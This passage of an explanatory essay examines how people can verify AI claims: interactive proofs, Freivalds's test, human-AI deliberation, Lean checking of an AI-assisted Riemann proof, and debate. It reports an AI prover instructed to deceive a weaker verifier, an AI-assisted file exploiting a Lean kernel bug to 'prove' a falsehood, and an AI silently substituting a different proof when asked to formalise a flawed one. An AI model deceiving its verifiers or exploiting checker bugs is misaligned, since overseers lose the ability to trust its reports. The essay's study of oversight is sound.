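The skipped seeds matter because the check establishes only where the seeds came from. Valsorda uses a separate argument to answer whether the NSA could have hidden a weakness. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to target a hypothetical class of weak curves by choosing among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about 2³⁰ seeds to choose from, which is far too few for this attack. To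 conclude that the curves are safe from it, an evaluator has to follow that argument or rely on someone who has.

### Interactive proofs

An evaluator can examine a certificate without asking questions, but for some claims asking them helps. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful *prover* tries to convince a much weaker *verifier* that a claim is true. The verifier asks partly random questions and then accepts or rejects the claim.

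In a standard illustration, a prover claims that one of two balls is red and the other green, but they look identical to a colour-blind verifier. The verifier holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A prover who can see the difference will always answer correctly. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right each time. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024.

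This test is complete because an honest prover always passes, and sound because a dishonest one almost always fails. Soundness has to hold for every strategy a prover could use, even with unlimited computing power. It also requires that the prover not know how the coin landed, because a prover who saw the coin could pass every round with identical balls.

The verifier never learns to see red and green, so a test like this can help when an AI uses categories that the evaluator lacks. But the test shows only that the prover can tell the balls apart. If one ball had a small scratch, a colour-blind prover could pass.

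A weak verifier can check far more if it can question the prover. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include deciding whether the first player can force a win in certain board games played on boards of any size, for which nobody knows a short certificate. However, the prover may need an impractical amount of computing power to answer the verifier's questions.

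### Freivalds's test

Random questions can also save work on a calculation that the verifier could do unaided. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for checking a claimed product of two matrices, rectangular grids of numbers. Each entry in the product of matrices A and B comes from multiplying the matching entries of a row of A and a column of B, then adding the results. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The whole product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

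Suppose an AI gives the answer C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), in which the last entry is wrong. The verifier chooses a random list t of zeros and ones, multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times t. If C were correct, the two would always agree. Two of the four possible choices of t expose the error.

| t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
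| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

If C is wrong, at least half of the possible lists t expose the error, whatever the size of the matrices. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. D then has a non-zero entry, say in row j and column k. If the other numbers in t stay fixed, changing the kth number from 0 to 1 changes the jth entry of D × t by the value of that non-zero entry, so the jth entry of D × t can be zero for at most one of the two choices. The test therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Ten rounds with fresh random lists all miss it with probability at most 1 in 1,024.

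For large matrices, the test takes much less work than redoing the multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Each round of the test takes at most about three million, so ten rounds take at most about 3% as many.

By Bayes' theorem, passing ten rounds multiplies the prior odds that the product is right by at least 1,024. If one in a hundred of the AI's products were right, a product that passed all ten rounds would have about a 91% chance of being right. Passing another ten would raise this to about 99.99%.

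Freivalds's bound holds for every wrong product, including one that an AI designed to deceive the verifier, unlike an error rate measured on a sample of false claims. But the AI must commit to C before the verifier picks t, because an AI that knew the verifier would pick (1, 0) could put all its errors in the second column without being caught.

### When the verifier is a person

The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops this assumption. Its prover is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and its verifier is a person who gets tired and makes mistakes.

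The main example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. A conflict would be easy to prove. If Lee gives a talk from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, those two entries are a certificate. But no two entries can prove that the whole schedule is free of conflicts. Before talking to the AI, the organiser therefore lists every requirement the schedule must meet, so that nothing the AI says can change the list. In each round, the organiser draws a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant records, and compares them with the originals.

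The organiser also keeps a running score, which starts at 1. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the claim immediately. If it passes, the organiser divides the score by q̄, where

**q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)**

Here q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. The formula pessimistically assumes that a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake. For example, if q is 0.5 and c is 0.9, then q̄ is 0.55, and each pass multiplies the score by about 1.8 instead of 2. The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20. The organiser also rejects the claim if they run out of time or energy first.

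The first theorem, soundness, is that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever strategy the AI uses. The proof treats the score like a gambler's money. When q̄ is 0.55, a false claim has at most a 55% chance of multiplying the score by 1/0.55 and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the score does not grow on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only games that are fair or worse has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20, however they decide when to stop.

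The second theorem is about completeness. Let a be the lowest probability that an honest AI gives an adequate answer in a given round. If K passes are enough to reach the threshold and the person has time for K rounds, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least

**a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_Kc_K**

Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent, but anyone applying them must supply values for q, c and a and show that they hold at every point the conversation could reach. The structure of the task can provide q, as it does for the schedule and for Freivalds's test. The value of c is harder to justify because it has to hold even if the AI gives accurate answers in a form the person is likely to misread. An average success rate from an experiment would not show that c holds in that case.

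The claim also has to stay the same during a review. If the AI revises the schedule, a new review begins, and the theorems do not limit the chance of error across many reviews. An AI that submitted 20 false schedules, each with an independent 5% chance of acceptance, would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### More checks catch more errors and reject more truths

The two theorems have opposing implications for adding checks, since each extra check makes the person more likely to catch a false claim but also more likely to reject a true one by mistake. How serious this tradeoff is depends on how much each check reveals.

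Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements and a false schedule may break only one of them. A random check then misses the problem 95% of the time. Even an organiser who never makes a mistake needs 59 random checks to bring the chance of accepting a false schedule below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. Checking all 20 requirements once would take less work and find the problem for certain. If a false claim instead fails half of all checks, five are enough, because 0.5⁵ is about 0.031.

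If the organiser carries out 99% of checks correctly and the AI always answers adequately, the number of checks rises from 59 to 60, and a true schedule may pass them all only about 55% of the time.

| Method | Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from 20 requirements | 60 | 4.8% | 55% |
| Reading all 20 requirements once | 20 | 1% | 82% |
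| Checks that half of false claims fail | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |

Longer lists make random draws even less practical. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 100 requirements and 90% accuracy, the organiser would need 332 passes. If the organiser drew at random in only a fifth of the rounds and spent the others following up suspicious entries, the number would rise to 1,663, because follow-up questions have no known chance of exposing an error, so they cannot count as evidence.

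Freivalds's test works well because multiplying by a random list mixes many entries together. If one entry in a million is wrong, looking at a random entry finds the error one time in a million, while the test finds it at least half the time. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved a much more general result, the PCP theorem. It implies that a prover can rewrite any formal proof, without making it unmanageably longer, so that a verifier who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols will probably detect a false proof. No comparable method exists for arguments in ordinary language.

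Zhang and colleagues also compare five rounds of Freivalds's test with multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices directly. They assume a person would do the direct multiplication correctly about 94% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong answer. Five rounds of the test reduce this to 3.3% and still accept a correct answer at least 91% of the time. Four rounds would accept too many wrong answers to meet their targets, and six would reject too many right ones. These figures depend on guesses about how demanding each task is. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, it would also meet both targets.

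### Simulations with AI verifiers

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with a second AI as the verifier and did not test any people. The verifier could question the prover about its answer to a multiple-choice problem, then accept or reject the answer. They counted how often the prover kept its first answer and the verifier accepted it. The problems came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. The likelihood ratio of the verifier's acceptance is the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones.

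| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | 0.8 |
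| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 2.0 |

Some of these ratios are rough because the GPT-5.4 and Gemini pairs had very few accepted wrong answers on GPQA Diamond. The Sonnet and Haiku pair is the most informative because it attempted both sets. Haiku's acceptance was fairly good evidence that Sonnet was right on the easier questions, but on the harder ones it was, if anything, slight evidence that Sonnet was wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and questioned only the parts it partly understood.

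Sonnet was also told to defend wrong answers on GPQA Diamond. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 of these answers when Sonnet was told only to argue for a plausible wrong answer, and 18 of 198 when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. The difference could easily be chance. These low rates are encouraging, but they cover only two kinds of deception, and soundness has to hold against every kind.

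The AI verifiers in the simulations carried out no prescribed checks and kept no score, so the simulations do not test the theorems. They show what can happen when a weaker party questions a stronger one without knowing how likely each question is to expose an error. A human evaluator who questions a chatbot until the answers seem satisfactory is usually in the same position.

### Conclusions without a cheap check

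Many conclusions have no known evidence that would settle them and that an evaluator could easily check. Often a claim has such evidence but its opposite doesn't. To show that a program can crash, an AI only has to supply an input that crashes it. To show that the program never crashes, the AI would have to show that no possible input crashes it, and no method can do this for all programs. A proof assistant, software that checks formal proofs, can help in particular cases. Similarly, a tissue sample can confirm pancreatic cancer, but a clear sample doesn't rule it out, because the sample may have missed the tumour.

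Even a perfect check tests only the claim as the evaluator wrote it. A schedule can match every record and still double-book Lee if the records are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that every claim is either true or false. They exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgements, where the parties may disagree about what would make an answer correct. The AI's advice to refuse the ceasefire depends partly on judgements like these. The government can still question the AI about the facts behind the advice, such as how many troops the enemy has moved, and compare the answers with its own intelligence. But it cannot write a list of requirements that only good advice would meet. Even if it checked a hundred facts and found them all correct, it could not put an upper limit on the probability that bad advice would have passed the same checks.

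## What does a proof checker establish about a proof no one can read?

Mathematicians, unlike the government, have an exact rule for what counts as a good argument. Every step of a formal proof must follow from earlier ones according to a fixed set of rules, so a computer can check the whole proof even when no person could read it. Anyone who accepts a theorem on this basis still has to trust a few things, and in November 2026 mathematicians examined each of them for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

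### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant that Microsoft first developed in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times. Mathematicians now use it with Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. In a Lean theorem, the statement comes before the symbol := and the proof comes after it:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
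```

The theorem is that if "A and B" is true, so is "B and A". The proof takes h, which stands for any proof of "A and B", and swaps its two halves. Lean then checks that each half proves what its new position requires. The first position requires a proof of B, and h.2, the second half of h, is one. If h.1 were there instead, Lean would reject the proof because h.1 proves A.

Few people write proofs in this much detail. A person or an AI usually writes shorter instructions, which other parts of Lean expand into a complete proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. *What is the kernel?* explains that keeping the kernel small and separate lets people use Lean's more convenient features without trusting that those features work correctly. Nor do they have to trust whoever wrote the proof, though they still have to trust the formal statement, the axioms and the kernel.

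The kernel checks what the author wrote, which may differ from what the author meant. Lean, for example, defines subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) so that 3 − 5 = 0. A reader who assumes ordinary subtraction may take a theorem about these numbers to mean something false. A person therefore has to judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal claim, a property called statement faithfulness.

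An axiom is a claim that a proof may use without proving it. Lean lets authors add their own, so someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. But Lean can also list every axiom a theorem depends on. Most of Mathlib needs only three standard ones. Roughly, these let one treat statements that imply each other as equal, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and treat a group of equivalent objects as a single object.

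Finally, the kernel is a computer program, and a bug in it could let a false theorem through.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to almost all complex numbers. Its zeros determine how closely one can estimate the number of primes below a given value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

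Levent Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November in a four-page note that linked to the Lean code. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge had tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that this version was more than 250,000 pages long and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

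The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement certifying that "both the statement and the proof" were correct (quoted in Mint, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. These accounts and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) show how people dealt with each possible doubt.

| Doubt | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
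| A file may contain an error or a gap | Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files, and dozens of other people rebuilt the project | No errors |
| The code may prove something easier | Two independent tools compared its statement with the one in Mathlib | Identical |
| The proof may assume what it should prove | Sutherland listed the axioms behind its five main theorems | Only the three standard axioms |
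| Lean's kernel may have a bug | Sutherland ran separate checkers called nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean | All accepted the proof |
| The files may contain malicious code | Checkers also read an inert export, a copy of the proof that contains only data | Accepted |

The comparison with Mathlib matters most to a human reader, since the statement is the one part of the project that a person has to understand. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding it to the library. In ordinary notation it says:

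**if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2**

A number theorist can compare this statement with a textbook in a minute. The only unfamiliar condition is s ≠ 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention and the statement excludes that point. Since the statement was in the library before anyone had a proof, nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

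The statement also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which is more technical. People can test a definition by proving things about it, and Mathlib already contains a proof that its zeta function equals the sum above wherever that sum converges. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also tested whether the new proof would yield other statements that mathematicians had shown to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A test like this could have exposed a problem if Mathlib's version had been subtly too weak.

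Some claims are much harder to state. Part of a famous problem in mathematical physics is to prove that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists. Mathematicians first have to decide what it means for a quantum theory to exist, and the problem's official description requires a theory that satisfies axioms at least as strong as certain standard ones. A kernel can check that a construction satisfies a list of axioms, but a person has to judge whether those axioms capture what physicists and mathematicians wanted.

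A Lean file can also contain programs that run when someone builds the project, and such a program could interfere with the check. Exporting the proof as inert data guards against this. For high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes, Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called comparator. The evaluator writes the theorem's statement in a trusted environment. Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation and converts it to inert data. It then has the kernel check the data and compares the theorem with the evaluator's statement, both out of the submitted code's reach.

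The separate checkers were quick, with Nanoda taking about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three. Five files exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps, but passed once Sutherland raised it. The official kernel was slower. It had checked every file, according to unwire.hk, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that it was still working through the full export on 22 November.

Con-leche and another checker in the joint statement, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. That is stronger evidence than a record of no mistakes so far. A proof like this still has to start from assumptions, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The proof also doesn't establish that the computer running the checker works properly.

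### A false theorem that two checkers accepted

A recent incident gave people a reason to want several checkers. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it even though it was wrong. The conjecture, which mathematicians believe is true, says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

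The file exploited a missing check in the kernel. Lean would normally have caught the error before it reached the kernel, but a program could bypass that step by sending a definition to the kernel directly. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of that report. Lean's release notes (2026) state that the exploit worked even through comparator.

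Nanoda does not have this bug, but a week-old version of it accepted Kumar's file too. According to the developers' account, which skybrian reposted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the old version had an unrelated bug. The error in Kumar's file was in a place the official kernel never checked, and the file used an expression there that the old nanoda wrongly allowed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI had seen a public report of the nanoda bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

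Kumar's file shows why an evaluator should be careful about multiplying the error rates of two proof checkers. If each missed one false proof in a thousand, both would miss only one in a million if their mistakes were independent. But checkers that share a design can share mistakes, and someone can deliberately write a file that exploits separate mistakes together. An AI that searches for anything Lean will accept may find a bug instead of a proof.

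More tests help up to a point. The Lean Kernel Arena runs dozens of checkers, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, on valid and invalid proofs, including 97 invalid ones that anyone can download. But *Lean4Lean* (2024) points out that soundness bugs usually come from errors the developer never thought of, which nobody will have written tests for. Proving a checker sound addresses that problem better than adding more tests.

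None of this gives much reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis. The proof could be wrong only if the official kernel had another undiscovered bug, nanoda had one that the same file could exploit, and con-leche's soundness proof also failed. Mathematicians also expected the hypothesis to be true, whereas a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have been a surprise.

### What Lean checked in the Navier–Stokes proof

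Alpöge released almost nothing for people to read, but when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, it published a long paper alongside Lean code. OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smooth flow to break down after a finite time. It described the Lean code as a formalisation of the results in the paper, so a reader might assume that Lean had checked the paper.

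Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that Lean can accept an AI's translation of a proof even when the original proof is wrong. They begin with a simple example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of it, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the expression itself equals 1. When they asked the AI to write that argument in Lean, it returned code that compiled but used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The AI had replaced the wrong proof with a right one, so Lean's approval was no evidence that the original proof was correct.

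They then compared OpenAI's paper with its code. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation whose solution can be rougher than the function F that goes into it. The paper and the code limit the roughness differently:

**Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄**

**Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅**

Here N⁻¹F is the solution, C and K are constants that can depend on m, and ‖F‖ₘ is the largest value of F or any of its derivatives up to the mth. The paper claims more than Lean checked, because its bound on m derivatives of the solution requires control of only m + 4 derivatives of F, while the bound in the Lean code requires m + 5.

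The difference comes from how the two arguments add up waves of different frequencies. In the paper, each wave's contribution shrinks with the third power of its frequency, and in the code with the fourth. Both totals are finite, because in two dimensions any power above the second is enough. The Lean proof therefore does not seem to need the fifth derivative, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. They also found that the paper and the code give different formulas and arguments for a bound on the effects of pressure.

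The theorem holds regardless, because F is smooth and so has as many derivatives as either version of the lemma could need, and the Lean code proves the final result by its own route. The paper still needs human reviewers, though. Suppose a mathematician is studying a family of smooth functions and knows a single bound that holds for all their derivatives up to the (m + 4)th but not for the next one. The paper's lemma would then give a single bound on m derivatives of all the solutions, but the version that Lean checked would not.

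Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, but people can still solve particular cases, just as they can prove that particular programs never crash. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the lemma with the code, it reported the missing derivative in under four minutes. An AI can evidently help find such mismatches, but finding some does not show that there are no others.

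The same caution will apply to explanations of the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge admitted in a footnote that his summary of Claude's part of the argument "might make zero sense". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft that explains the methods. Lean verified the 17 million lines but neither of these texts, so mistakes in both would not cast doubt on the theorem.

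### Do computer proofs make mathematics empirical?

Philosophers began arguing about proofs like these after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions and checked them by computer because doing so by hand was too much work.

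Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. They had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through it from beginning to end. Nobody could do that with the computer's part of this proof, so mathematicians had to rely on engineering and physics to believe that the machine had done what it was supposed to do. Tymoczko concluded that they knew the theorem partly by experiment, which had not been true of earlier theorems.

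Tymoczko compared relying on a computer in a proof to a story about Martian mathematicians. The greatest of them, Simon, starts justifying some of his results with "Simon says", and the others accept this as a method of proof because they admire him. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" has the same form. The difference is that people have good evidence that computers are reliable, but this evidence is empirical.

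Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in *Computer Proof* (1980) that an argument can be a proof even if nobody can survey it. On Teller's view, people want proofs to be surveyable so that they can check them, and a computer extends their means of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that Tymoczko was wrong to treat reliance on empirical beliefs as unique to computer proofs, because mathematicians who calculate by hand also rely on such beliefs, including the belief that they have copied the figures correctly.

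Tyler Burge (1998) argued in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* that someone who accepts a theorem from a computer can be justified a priori, meaning that the force of the justification does not come from sense experience. He thought that seeing the screen only gives the person access to the theorem, as seeing the symbols on a page does for a mathematician. On his view, the justification comes from a general entitlement to accept what a rational source appears to present as true, unless there is reason for doubt. Burge had already defended a similar view of testimony, and he thought computers could qualify as rational sources because they carry out reasoning that people built into them.

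The two views differ most when an evaluator knows little. Suppose someone sees only the message that Lean found no errors and knows nothing about Lean's reliability. Burge could allow that this person is entitled to rely on the message, while Tymoczko would ask for evidence about the machine. The views agree more closely once there is a specific reason for doubt. The discovery of the July bug was a defeater for anyone using an unpatched kernel, whether their original justification was empirical or a priori.

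In the Riemann case, the evaluators had empirical evidence from several checkers and made a deliberate effort to collect more, so they did not need Burge's entitlement. Tymoczko's description fits what they did. However, this evidence was about proof checkers, which are comparatively small programs that people designed and can inspect, so the evaluators did not need any evidence that Claude is reliable or rational.

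### What is missing without understanding

For most of the history of mathematics, people had to follow a proof to check it, so the same text both convinced them that a theorem was true and explained why. Lean can check a proof that no one has followed, so people can now be convinced that a theorem is true without understanding why. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the leading geometer William Thurston considered which of the two matters more. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in the New Indian Express, quotes his view that mathematicians should judge their success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

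Thurston thought the argument over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. He also recalled that as a young man he had proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and had written them up in a style that assumed a lot of background. Other mathematicians soon began to leave the subject. The theorems were correct, but Thurston came to believe he had given people answers when they wanted a way of thinking they could use themselves.

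The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar complaint about the Riemann proof. He appreciated the progress but said mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, and he compared it to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. Mathematicians had prized the problem because they expected a solution to require new ideas or reveal a new connection between fields. The code may well contain such ideas, but at first nobody could say what they were.

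HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* describes interviews from before Alpöge's announcement, in which the interviewer asked several mathematicians how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean had verified but no human could understand. Jordan Ellenberg replied that an enormous Lean proof that nobody could read would not be a proof for him. Alex Kontorovich said that he does mathematics to understand, so he would want to ask the AI how it had solved the problem. He accepted that people need rigorous proofs because their intuitions can be wrong, but he distinguished understanding something from confirming that understanding with a proof.

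Leo de Moura, who created Lean, was more welcoming. He would check the formal statement and run several different kernels. If they agreed, he would regard the result as a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first. The Lean and Mathlib communities did more or less this. Ellenberg and de Moura could both accept that the theorem is true, since Ellenberg was describing what he wants from a proof and de Moura was describing what would make him confident of the result.

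Daniel Litt distinguished between proofs that are hard to understand because nobody has explained them well and proofs so complicated that a person could not read them in a lifetime. He expected many mathematicians to work on understanding the first kind, perhaps with help from AI. The second kind would make them more confident of something they already believed, but would not change their working lives very much. Nobody yet knows which kind the Riemann proof is, because the 250,000-page draft, which its author calls slop, is badly explained, and a good explanation might be much shorter.

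A verified theorem is useful as a premise even without an explanation. Ken Ono, another of the mathematicians in the interviews, estimated that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. People can now use the results that depend on it without that assumption, but they have to check exactly which version each paper assumes. Alpöge's code also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every wider family, so a paper that assumes it for a family the code doesn't cover remains conditional.

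A verified proof can also be the starting point for an explanation. De Moura suggested that researchers could divide a long proof into parts and study them separately. Lean makes this easier because every intermediate result has an exact statement, and anyone who finds a simpler argument for one can have the kernel check it before substituting it for the original. Formalisation projects often use a blueprint, which maps the main statements and how they depend on one another. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the one Kontorovich designed for the prime number theorem. People normally write the blueprint before the code, but for the Riemann proof they would have to derive the blueprint from the code. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hoped that AI would eventually become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them.

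The history of the four-colour theorem is less encouraging. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that the proof assistant Coq could check. Both efforts made the theorem more certain, but they still relied on a computer to go through the cases. Tao pointed out in the interviews that nobody has found a conceptually clear proof in fifty years of looking.

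Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still working through it. If it is right, it may show them why the hypothesis is true, but they would be much less sure of its individual steps than of Alpöge's until someone formalised it.

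The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. It requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians around the world. A number theorist who needs the hypothesis for a calculation does not have to wait that long.

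## Can AI systems arguing against each other help a weaker judge?

Most conclusions rest on arguments that nobody can write out for Lean to check. An evaluator who questions an AI about such an argument may not know where the argument is weakest, but a second AI might. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and nobody argues for the other.

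### One path through a large argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs to win debates in front of a judge. Each AI would be rewarded for persuading the judge, so it would have an incentive to expose the other's false statements. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

In their first example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI, Alice, suggests Alaska, and another, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover the beaches, the weather and every other destination. But if both AIs always choose their best argument, the judge needs to hear only one line of points and replies.

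Their example about counting primes is more exact. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. The judge can add and test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't want to test all of them. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

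| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 56–59 |
| 56–59 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 56–57 |
| 56–57 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 57 |

Alice now has to claim that 57 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 19. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the primes below a billion would take only about 30 rounds. If Alice had given the right total and split it correctly each time, Bob would have had no wrong half to dispute.

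Irving and his co-authors proved more generally that a judge who can make only quick checks can use debate to settle the same large class of problems that interactive proofs cover. A judge who only receives an answer and supporting evidence from one AI can settle just the problems that have short certificates. But the theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that both AIs always make the best possible move, however much computing that takes. Bob, for instance, has to know the correct count for every range. Irving and his co-authors call the theorem an analogy for debates in ordinary language, where people would have to test whether lies are harder to defend than to refute.

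### Errors that neither side can find

Early experiments exposed a problem with assuming optimal play. Around 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate simple but counterintuitive physics questions, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters on the wrong side could build long, complicated chains of argument to which their opponents had no short, simple reply. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

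Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. Both AIs can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors and neither AI can find them. One AI, Alice, claims that the number is prime anyway, and supports this by dividing the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claiming that none of them contains a factor.

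Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If he picks a range at random, Alice's claim about it has a nine in ten chance of being true. Alice can then divide that range into ten again. After three such rounds, Bob has only about a one in a thousand chance of having picked the range with the false claim every time. The judge will therefore usually check a true statement and decide for Alice.

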